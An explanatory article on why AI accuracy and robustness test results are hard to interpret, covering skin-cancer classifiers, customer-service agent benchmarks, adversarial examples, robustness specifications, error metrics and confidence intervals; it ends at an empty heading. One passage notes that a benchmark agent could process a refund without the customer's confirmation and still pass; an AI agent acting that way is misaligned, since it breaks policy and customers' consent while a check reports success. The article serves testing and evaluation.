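# Why test results on AI reliability are hard to interpret

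## What accuracy and robustness tests measure, and how opacity limits what they show

An AI system is reliable if it does its job dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. Testers look for evidence of this mainly by running the system on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right, which gives an accuracy score. Then they change something, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a request, and count again. Comparing the two counts measures robustness, which is how well the system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change in stated ways.

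Both figures describe only the cases that the testers ran. A clinic or a shop wants to know how the system will handle new cases, so it needs some reason to believe that the system will treat them like the tested ones. For most current AI systems, that reason is weak. They rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of example data. Nobody writes rules for the network to follow, and testers can rarely tell from the weights what it will do with a new input.

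Many people still act on test results. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, use them to choose between versions and to support what they tell customers. Testing bodies examine systems that others built. According to *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 report by Adel, McCrory and colleagues from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, a developer may need such a third party because it lacks the skills in-house, or because a sensitive use or a regulation calls for an independent assessment. Regulators need results to decide whether a system may stay on the market, and the EU's AI Act requires both accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. Users have the hardest question, because a doctor with one patient wants to know whether the system is right this time, and an average over a thousand other patients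 only partly answers that.

### Testing a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. A skin-cancer classifier, for example, takes a photograph of a skin lesion and estimates the probability that it is a melanoma rather than a harmless mole. Its developers divide a collection of already diagnosed images into three parts. The classifier learns from the training set. The developers use the validation set to tune settings and to catch overfitting, where a classifier does well on its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. They hold back the test set until the end. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. If it labels 910 of 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 91%.

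Holding images back from training matters because a network could score perfectly on its training images by memorizing them. The score on held-out images is a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on new images only if those are collected in the same way as the test images. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, an August 2026 comment on AI in dermatology, contrasts test lesions, which somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed, with the unselected and imperfectly lit lesions that clinicians see.

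A robustness test introduces some of those differences deliberately. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that matched or beat dermatologists at telling melanomas from moles. They rotated and flipped the test images and altered brightness and contrast. Rotating a photograph doesn't change the mole, so the prediction should stay the same. The changes produced wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the set of images. The model that the team reported in detail also gave conflicting predictions for 24 of the 79 lesions that had several unedited photographs from the same setting.

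The median shift in the estimated probability across the edited images was small, at 1.4 percentage points. But the classifier flagged a lesion in the repeat-photograph set whenever its estimate passed 20.9%, so even a small shift can change whether a lesion close to that threshold is flagged.

Those models are now five years old, but newer ones show gaps of the same sort. In October 2026 Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, reported on a classifier trained on images from dermoscopes, the magnifying instruments that dermatologists use. Its score fell from 74.3% on images like those to 54.9% on smartphone photographs. (The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each diagnosis and averages over the diagnoses.)

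### Testing an agent

The second example is a customer-service agent, which is a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) connected to software tools that let it look up orders, issue refunds or change bookings. It is harder to test because many different conversations can lead to a good outcome.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *τ-bench* by checking the outcome. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. The agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, which are its only way to reach a database. The designers word each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and a program checks whether the database ends in that state. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will settle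 for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change it makes to the database and its messages contain the two correct sums, 54.04 and 41.64.

The check is fast and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it is incomplete. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, and still pass.

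Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put this benchmark and a second one, for general assistants, through a fuller set of conditions. They tested 15 models with release dates from early 2024 to mid 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with nothing changed. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and altered data formats and the names of tool settings. They express robustness as a ratio, capped at 1:

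robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ accuracy under the original conditions

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% (made-up figures) scores 0.85, the ratio of the second figure to the first. An agent that drops from 40% to 34% gets the same score, so the ratio means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Most of the models handled failing tools and altered formats well. Many still had trouble when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They also often failed a task on one run and solved it on another, even though nothing had changed. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but the team's overall reliability score improved only a little, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks. That score combines consistency between runs, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its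 results.

### Five terms

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of cases a system gets right | How many held-out lesions it labels correctly |
| Robustness | How well a system keeps up its performance when inputs or conditions change in stated ways | Whether the label stays correct after a rotation or a change of camera |
| Reliability | Whether a system does its job dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions | Whether a clinic can depend on it through a year of ordinary use |
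| Explainability | How far people can get the reasons for an output in a form they can understand and check | Whether a doctor can find out what in the image led to "melanoma" |
| Traceability | The ability to link a result to the exact system, data and measurement behind it, or an output to its causes | Whether an auditor can tie a reported 91% to one software version and one set of images |

Definitions of accuracy and robustness vary. The AI Act uses "accuracy" broadly, for how well a system performs its intended task. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks from two international standards organisations, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No finite set of tests could establish that a system meets this definition.

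Robustness is one part of reliability, and accuracy is not a substitute for either. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They argue that an average benchmark score measures only a system's capability. Explainability is harder to quantify than accuracy because it depends on the reader. Adel and colleagues describe two clinicians who receive the same explanation, which one finds sound and the other finds unacceptable.

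### Steel beams, program code and neural networks

Every test covers a sample, including the tests that engineers have trusted for a century. The difference lies in what else the tester knows.

Suppose a steel beam sags 2 mm under a load of 10 kilonewtons and 4 mm under 20. Within the range where steel springs back, sag is proportional to load, so an engineer can calculate that the beam will sag 3 mm under 15 kilonewtons without testing that load. The test only has to confirm that this beam behaves as beams do. The software engineer David Parnas made the general point in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), essays he wrote on resigning from a panel that advised the US missile-defence programme. He argued that systems described by continuous functions hold "no hidden surprises" because, as long as their components stay within their normal range, small changes in input always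 bring correspondingly small changes in output.

Conventional software doesn't guarantee that similar inputs will produce similar results. Changing one digit can send a program down a different path, and Parnas considered this a basic reason why software is less reliable than bridges or amplifiers. But programmers can read the program's text. If one line blocks refunds on orders more than 30 days old, a tester can try days 29, 30 and 31 and reasonably expect day 12 to give the same result as day 29, because the same lines handle both.

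Analyzing a program's code can extend test results to untested inputs. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) note that the result of running a program applies only to the input values tried. They combine such tests with a proof that the function under test is monotonic, meaning that its output moves in only one direction as the input rises. The outputs at two tested inputs then set limits on the output for every input between them.

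Large programs are still not transparent. Parnas also observed that even well-organised software surprises its makers, because people cannot keep track of all the ways its parts interact. But such software is considerably more transparent than a neural network.

The share of code that a test runs is nearly useless for judging how thoroughly it checks a neural network, since the code carries out much the same arithmetic whatever the input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for every network in the comparison, but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. For an ordinary program, running more of the statements raises the chance of finding a fault, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains, and researchers have tried counting activated neurons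 as a substitute for neural networks.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, is a poor measure of how thoroughly the network has been tested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of neurons, and for one small digit-reading network two inputs were enough. Failures still turned up after coverage had reached 100%. A branch in a program applies a single readable rule to all the inputs that reach it, so a tester can see when the same lines handle two different inputs. A neuron contributes to many different answers, in combination with many other neurons, so seeing it active once tells the tester very little about how the network will handle other inputs.

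### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

A system is opaque when people cannot work out from its parts why it gives the outputs it does. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments hide how their systems work to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming them. Most people lack the expertise to read code or a model even when they can see it. And some models use mathematics on such a large scale that their operation does not match the steps of human reasoning, so even experts cannot follow it.

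Access to the model removes only the secrecy. A shop that rents its customer-service agent through a provider's online interface cannot see the weights, but a contract or a regulator's order could give it access. The shop could then hire specialists to make up for its own lack of expertise. The model's scale would still be an obstacle for the specialists, as it is for the provider's own engineers, who have the weights but cannot tell from them why the agent refunded one customer and refused another.

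Even small networks are hard to interpret. One with 784 inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has about 89,000 weights, and an answer depends on nearly all of them together. Looking at one neuron at a time may not help much. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the images that most strongly activated a single neuron shared visible features, such as a particular pen stroke, but that the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons had just as much in common. Researchers have since developed better ways to look inside networks, but these give partial accounts.

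Developers can avoid some of this opacity by choosing another kind of model. Pan and colleagues note that older expert systems ran on explicit rules that anyone with the training could inspect. For fairly simple tasks where understanding the prediction is essential, Adel and colleagues recommend decision trees, which reach an answer through a readable series of questions. But deep networks handle complex data such as images better, so skin-cancer classifiers use them.

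Access to a model's weights still helps testers, who can calculate how each small change to an input would change the output and use the results to search for failures.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues carried out such a search in 2013. One of their networks, with the dimensions given above, classified handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. It made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of the test images, so it was very good by the usual measure.

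They then looked for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for a change r that minimises

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while every pixel stays within the range from black to white. The loss is a number that falls as the network moves towards answering l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. By adjusting c, the search homes in on a change that is small but still succeeds. The results were the first adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that the system gets them wrong.

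On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. A tester who measured accuracy and then added moderate random noise would have recorded excellent results both times. Szegedy and colleagues describe the failures as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. On AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, changes that were hard to notice made it label a set of different pictures as an ostrich.

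These results show that a neural network's output can change very steeply in a few directions, even though the network may be a continuous function, as the beam's response is. A tester who does not know where this happens cannot make the engineer's inference from a tested case to similar ones, because a near-copy of a tested image may get a different answer. The results do not measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, since somebody has to construct the altered images.

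*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took the finding as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". Defences have helped only partly, and theorists are still studying the causes, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Classifiers can be fragile without being opaque. Szegedy and colleagues also reduced accuracy to zero when they attacked linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values. A tester can work out from a linear classifier's weights which change will flip an answer, but has to search for such a change in a deep network. If the search finds nothing, the tester may have just looked in the wrong place.

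## Stating what must stay stable, and against which changes

Someone has to choose which changes to make before a robustness test can start. The phrase "under any circumstances" in the 2021 ISO/IEC definition doesn't help with that choice, and a note to the definition includes hardware failure as well as unusual inputs. ISO/IEC (2025) kept the wording in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks.

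Nobody can test a system in every possible circumstance. A colour photograph with n pixels stores three values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels, so there are up to 256^(3n) possible images (ISO/IEC, 2023). For a thumbnail of 10 by 10 pixels, that is 256^300, which has more than 700 digits. English has infinitely many valid sentences. Testers can estimate from a random sample how often the system fails, but a single failure outside the sample would disprove a claim that it works under "any circumstances".

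A claim that a system stays reliable under every change is false if the system makes any mistakes. For a photo classifier, one such change replaces each photograph with a picture that the classifier gets wrong. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents a similar theorem, but its printed proof works only for guarantees that allow no failures. The replacement example still supports the same practical conclusion, that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies the mix of cases and the family of changes.

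Other definitions are looser or narrower. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, defines robustness as holding "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated. A system could meet that definition by handling a few easy changes. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that computer vision researchers have used "robustness" for anything from plain accuracy on held-out images to resistance to deliberate attacks.

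### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues divide the question into two parts. One part, "robustness of what", is about which aspect of performance has to hold up. A children's video filter should let very little harmful material through, even if it also rejects many harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifter detector as long as it catches most thieves. In either case, someone who tracked only overall accuracy could miss the errors that matter.

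"Robustness to what" asks which changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues name three things that narrow the choice:

- The use case covers the task and the place of use. A system that reads hospital scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses.
- The data determine what form a change can take. Images suffer from noise and blur, while texts have typos, substituted words and changes of style.
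- The model matters because designs differ in their weak points. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can raise accuracy and yet make some networks easier to attack.

Tamponi and colleagues, who want field-specific standards to supplement general ones, compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in images. One team tested a kidney-cancer classifier for tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context call for very different tests. The example only partly supports this, because the kidney-cancer team also trained on one collection of slides and tested on another, so a change of hospital was relevant there too. Both teams chose sensible tests, but testing for one kind of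 change doesn't show that the other was unimportant.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, break a robustness claim into four parts. The target is the thing that has to stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range over which the modifier may change, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. (This "domain" is a range of changes. The intended domain, discussed below, is the range of inputs and conditions that a system is designed for.) In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

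d(T, T when M is set to m) ≤ α for every m in D

where d measures the difference between the two values of T, D is the domain and α is the tolerance. For the skin-cancer classifier, T might be its accuracy, M the brightness of the photograph, D everything from 20% darker to 20% brighter, and α two percentage points. These figures are made up. With an accuracy of 91% on the original photographs, the classifier has to stay at 89% or above at every brightness in the range.

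The words "for every" make this a strict requirement. If accuracy is 90% at most brightness levels but 84% at the darkest, the classifier fails, even if such dark photographs are rare. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this requirement with estimates of uncertainty, which give unlikely scenarios less weight. A clinic that never works in such poor light has a good reason to leave that level out of the range, but it should do so before the test, because removing it afterwards turns a fail into a pass without changing the classifier.

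The target, meaning what must stay stable, also needs to be stated precisely. Suppose a classifier gets 910 of 1,000 lesions right both before and after a change in lighting. It could have lost 40 correct answers and gained 40 others, so 80 patients would receive a different result even though its accuracy is unchanged. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat a model's performance and its individual predictions as separate targets. Researchers also disagree about using accuracy to measure robustness. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises this use for lacking a theoretical justification and proposes a different measure.

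### Properties a tester can specify

ISO/IEC describes four kinds of property. The examples here apply them to the classifier and the customer-service agent, with made-up limits.

| Property | What it concerns | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the input changes | The label stays "melanoma" when a tester rotates the photograph |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input changes | A slight change in brightness moves the estimated probability by no more than 3 percentage points |
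| Relevance | Which inputs have most influence on the output | The lesion has more influence than a ruler lying next to it |
| Reachability | Which states an agent can get into over a series of steps | The agent cannot reach a state in which it has refunded one order twice |

Stability suits a system that chooses between labels, while sensitivity suits one that produces a quantity. In its guide on robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, whose dose may vary with the readings but must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the share of sick patients that a test detects, so a report on a medical classifier should state which meaning it uses.

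A specification has to list changes that should affect the output as well as changes that shouldn't, because a skin-cancer classifier that answers "mole" to every image is perfectly stable but misses every cancer. The classifier should respond when a mole develops an irregular border. Similarly, in one of the draft standard's examples, a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a program for judging the text's mood becomes more confident that it is positive, or at least not much less confident.

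Tests of relevance rely on methods for explaining outputs, and ISO/IEC warns that findings about one input may not apply to others. Reachability is hard to test by sampling because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five options at each of ten steps has 9,765,625 possible paths, and the customer's replies multiply that number further. The draft recommends sampling only where the range of possible outputs is small enough.

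Any of these requirements can be local or global. A local requirement covers inputs close to one tested input. In an ISO/IEC example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and the label must stay the same under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Meeting this requirement for one photograph does not guarantee that the network will meet it for another. A global requirement covers all valid inputs, so "valid" has to be defined. This is feasible for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, where each input has a meaning and an expected range of values. It is much harder for photographs, because a single pixel value means nothing by itself.

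Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that it is too strict to require globally that no change below a fixed size ever alters a label. Suppose a series of realistic photographs leads from a melanoma to a harmless mole, and each picture differs from the previous one by less than that size. If the classifier labels the first picture "melanoma", it must give the second the same label, and so on until it labels the mole "melanoma" as well. If such a series connects any two realistic pictures, only a classifier that gives every realistic picture the same label can meet the requirement.

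The argument fails where a clear gap separates the classes, but many tasks have borderline cases. Hornischer considers two weaker requirements. The first lets the permitted change shrink near the border, which is too lenient because an ordinary network would then count as robust in recognising melanomas however badly it was trained. The second requires the label to hold for most nearby inputs, say 70%, and looks more promising. For the skin-cancer classifier, this means the specification has to allow some borderline lesions to change label.

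### Inside and outside the intended domain

A system's intended domain is the set of inputs and conditions its makers designed it for. ISO/IEC gives the example of a face detector with conditions that a tester can check. Faces have to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face should be visible, and performance gets worse once the camera is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

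The draft standard uses a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany to show the difference between robustness inside and outside the domain. Background voices, a cheap microphone or a damaged audio file are inside the domain because they can all occur in normal use. English technical terms that have become part of German are also inside it, even though they are unusual. Austrian German is outside because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers lets a buyer in Vienna know what to expect, but it doesn't mean that the makers designed it for those speakers.

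A change in the mix of inputs can also take a system outside its domain. Suppose the makers of a speech recogniser expected equal numbers of male and female speakers, and it gets 85% of men's sentences and 95% of women's right (made-up figures). With that mix, its overall accuracy is 90%. In a workplace where 80% of the speakers are men, its accuracy falls to 87%, although it handles each voice as before.

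Because the provider defines the domain, it can improve its results by defining the domain narrowly. If the skin-cancer classifier does badly on smartphone photographs, the provider can limit the domain to dermoscope images, and the failures no longer count against robustness inside the domain. That is honest as long as clinics know about the limit and can keep to it. If patients will send in smartphone photographs anyway, the result outside the domain is the one that matters. A provider can also have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person, in which case testers need to measure how reliably it detects them.

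### Where the list of changes comes from

The ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to draw up the list. The top-down approach divides the intended domain into conditions, such as weather, lighting and the state of the road for a self-driving car. For the skin-cancer classifier, a team might list the camera, lighting, skin tone, part of the body, hair, and surgical ink marks. The draft recommends this approach at the start of a project, when there is no record of failures to learn from.

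A top-down list contains only the conditions its writers thought of. It also tends to treat them separately, whereas a real photograph can be dark, blurred and partly covered by hair at once. The draft calls for tests of meaningful combinations, but ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 possible combinations, and someone has to decide which are meaningful.

Bottom-up work starts with failures seen in real data and groups them into types. It can find problems nobody had listed, and it shows which familiar problems matter in practice. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system that had matched certified eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Any top-down list would probably have included lighting, but only use in clinics could show how often poor lighting would stop the system from working.

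A bottom-up list misses failures that nobody notices. If the classifier flags a harmless mole, a biopsy soon reveals the error, but if it clears a melanoma, the patient may be diagnosed at another hospital a year later, and the provider may never hear of it. Customers who give up on a customer-service agent don't necessarily complain either. The records also come only from places where people already use the system, so they reveal little about a new country or a new type of camera. A team therefore needs both lists, and it should look for missed cases instead of waiting for reports.

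### A detector of false police reports

AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, gives an example test for a system that classifies police reports as true or false. According to the system's risk analysis, particular keywords might trigger a classification. The worst error would be to label a true report as false, because the police might then not handle it properly. The system should therefore respond consistently when the text varies slightly.

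To check this, the testers select equal numbers of true and false reports. They use a broad collection of Spanish words to generate new versions of each report, with 5% of the words changed at random. Then they compare the system's response to the new versions with its response to the originals. AESIA calls the property "sensitivity", although a uniform response is closer to what ISO/IEC calls stability. The example includes no pass mark and no check that the altered reports keep their original meaning.

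Without that check, the results are hard to interpret. The test changes ten words in a 200-word report. If "stole" becomes "lent", the report no longer describes a crime, and a different label might be correct. If "the" becomes "purple", the sentence stops making sense and no label is clearly right. When the label changes, the system could be at fault or could be responding reasonably to a different text, and the testers can't tell which without reading the altered report.

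The altered texts also don't look much like real variation. Two officers' reports of the same robbery will differ in sentence order, level of detail, abbreviations and typing errors, but neither officer will insert random words from a dictionary. Using a random generator doesn't avoid this problem. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that people still define the range that random changes come from, and that this range only approximates what happens in the world.

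The test is also bad at finding the very fault that prompted it. Imagine a crude detector that labels a report false whenever the word "insurance" appears in it. In a 200-word report that contains the word once, ten random changes have only a 5% chance of removing it. In a report without the word, ten random picks from a collection of 50,000 words have a 0.02% chance of adding it. This detector depends entirely on one keyword, yet it would keep its label for about 95% of the altered reports in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. (These figures assume that every word is equally likely to change.)

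A better test would remove or insert suspect keywords while keeping the facts the same, with Spanish speakers confirming that the meaning had not changed. Testers could also have several officers write up the same incident. They should count true reports that become "false" separately from changes in the other direction, because the first kind is much more serious according to the risk analysis.

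AESIA adds a second check based on word frequencies. The testers set aside a control group of reports and count how often certain words occur in each. From these counts they build a function that labels every report in the group correctly. They then compare the system's predictions with the function's, both for the control group and for other reports. Agreement on the other reports is hard to interpret, because nobody has shown that the function labels them correctly. It might even be a warning sign, since a system that behaves like a word counter could depend on keywords, which was the concern in the risk analysis.

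### One classifier, two specifications

Suppose a developer and a hospital both want to know whether a skin-cancer classifier can cope with poor lighting. They agree on the photographs and the range of brightness, and they run a single test on 200 melanomas and 800 harmless moles (invented figures). The classifier does worst at the darkest setting.

| | Normal lighting | Darkest setting |
|---|---|---|
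| Melanomas flagged, out of 200 | 170 | 150 |
| Moles cleared, out of 800 | 740 | 750 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Share of melanomas flagged | 85% | 75% |

The classifier passes under the developer's specification, because accuracy falls by one percentage point and the specification allows a fall of up to two. It fails under the hospital's specification, because the share of melanomas flagged falls by ten points and the specification allows a fall of up to five.

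Both requirements are reasonable. In dim photographs, this classifier labels more lesions "harmless", so it misses 20 more melanomas but correctly identifies 10 more moles. Accuracy reflects only the net loss of 10 correct answers. If the developer's data sheet described the classifier only as "robust to changes in lighting", a doctor would have no way of knowing that it misses 50 melanomas in dim photographs instead of 30.

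## Reading an accuracy score: types of error, sample size and faulty answer keys

The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but doesn't specify a metric or a number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) divide the provider's task into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what level to accept. The acceptable level depends on the other three choices, because a pass mark of 90% means little unless the provider specifies what the percentage measures. Using melanoma detection as an example, the researchers argue that each choice, even one that looks purely technical, involves a judgment about which errors matter most.

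### Types of error and base rates

Suppose 100,000 people use a skin-cancer detector and 200 of them have a melanoma (invented figures). A program that answers "no" to everybody is right 99,800 times. Its accuracy is 99.8%, and it finds no cancers. A more useful detector might flag 90% of the melanomas and correctly clear 95% of the healthy people:

| | Melanoma | No melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 4,990 |
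| Cleared | 20 | 94,810 |

This detector's accuracy is (180 + 94,810) ÷ 100,000, or about 95%. The useless program beats it by almost five points because nearly everyone is healthy, so the healthy people largely determine the score. Other metrics separate the two much better. ("Sensitivity" has its medical meaning here.)

| Metric | Calculation | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all answers | 95.0% | 99.8% |
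| Sensitivity, or recall | Melanomas flagged ÷ all melanomas | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Healthy people cleared ÷ all healthy people | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | Melanomas flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 3.5% | Undefined |
| Negative predictive value | Healthy people cleared ÷ everyone cleared | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 92.5% | 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.067 | 0 (by convention) |

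Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a real app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. The headline they cite calls this accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which sounds more like negative predictive value. In the population above, the program that always answers "no" also scores 99.8% on that metric. A buyer therefore needs to know which metric the figure refers to and how common melanoma was among the people tested.

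The share of people who have a condition is its base rate, and precision depends heavily on it. When the detector screens the general population, only about 1 in 29 people it flags has a melanoma. In a hospital clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have a melanoma, the same detector would raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so its precision would be 82%. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of melanomas than the general population, so precision measured on them will be higher than precision in screening. Sensitivity and specificity change less between groups, but they can still differ. Hospital patients, for instance, may have more advanced melanomas, which are easier to recognise.

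AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier's estimated probabilities rank cases, regardless of the threshold for flagging them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen mole. If two melanomas get 0.8 and 0.3 and three moles get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the melanoma has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A clinic cannot tell from this figure how many melanomas the classifier will miss at the threshold the clinic uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn that AUROC can mislead when one class is extremely rare.

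None of these metrics shows whether 20 missed melanomas are worse than 4,990 false alarms. One way to compare them is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The detector then has a penalty of 20U + 4,990, and the program that always answers "no" has a penalty of 200U, so the detector does better if U is above about 28. Many doctors would probably accept that a missed melanoma is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service on a single scale is ethically controversial.

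### Combining metrics

Two detectors can have the same F1 score and make very different mistakes. Suppose detector A finds 120 of 200 melanomas and raises 13 false alarms, while detector B finds 180 and raises 120 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.72, but A misses 80 melanomas and B misses 20.

A more general version of the score lets the provider give recall extra weight by raising a parameter β above 1:

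Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. The ranking now reflects a preference for finding melanomas, but it is hard to tell from the formula how many false alarms the provider would accept to find one more melanoma. A weighted sum is easier to interpret, although it becomes unwieldy with many metrics.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting the metrics separately, because auditors and clinics can then tell which errors a system makes. The provider still has to balance these errors against one another, but does so openly by setting a separate pass mark for each metric.

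### Test sets and confidence intervals

The choice of test cases also affects the score. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. This is difficult with several characteristics at once, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin tones and two diagnoses make 96 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 images would have an average of about ten for each and perhaps none for some. If developers instead match each characteristic separately, the test can give a poor estimate for a group defined by several of them, such as black women.

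Even a well-chosen test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If testers drew many test sets in the same way and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a classifier that labels 910 of 1,000 lesions correctly, the interval runs from 89.2% to 92.8%. If 200 of those lesions are melanomas and the classifier flags 170 of them, its sensitivity is 85%, with an interval from about 80% to 90%. This interval is wider because the sensitivity estimate uses only the 200 melanomas and not the 800 moles.

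A random sample of 1,000 people from the screening population would contain only two melanomas on average. Testers therefore add more melanoma cases, and then have to recalculate precision for the real base rate.

For metrics such as F1, which have no simple formula for a confidence interval, testers can use bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the metric. After doing this several thousand times, they use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

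Both methods need adjusting when cases are related. Five photographs of one patient share the same skin and often the same camera, so the fifth provides less new information than a photograph of a stranger. If each patient contributes m photographs, the effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 1,000 photographs, five per patient and ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 333, and the margin around 91% grows from 1.8 to 3.1 points. Testers who use bootstrapping can allow for this by resampling whole patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also suggest dividing the data by patient rather than by image, which gives a better idea of performance on new patients.

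Repeated attempts by an agent raise the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 customer-service tasks five times, for a total of 130 attempts. For an accuracy of 83%, the margin of error is between about 6 points, if all 130 attempts are independent, and about 14 points, if the five attempts at each task always have the same result.

### The rule of three

When a system passes every test, the interval formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. Bootstrapping fails too, because it resamples results that contain no failures. The tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

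If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 tests if the plan allows for one failure.

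The tests must also resemble real use, and the grader must catch every failure. If the grader misses half of them at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Related test cases can raise it much more. A shop could produce 30,000 test conversations by rewording 300 requests 100 times each. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the shop has only 300 independent tests and can only claim a failure rate below 1%.

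### Failure rates too low to test

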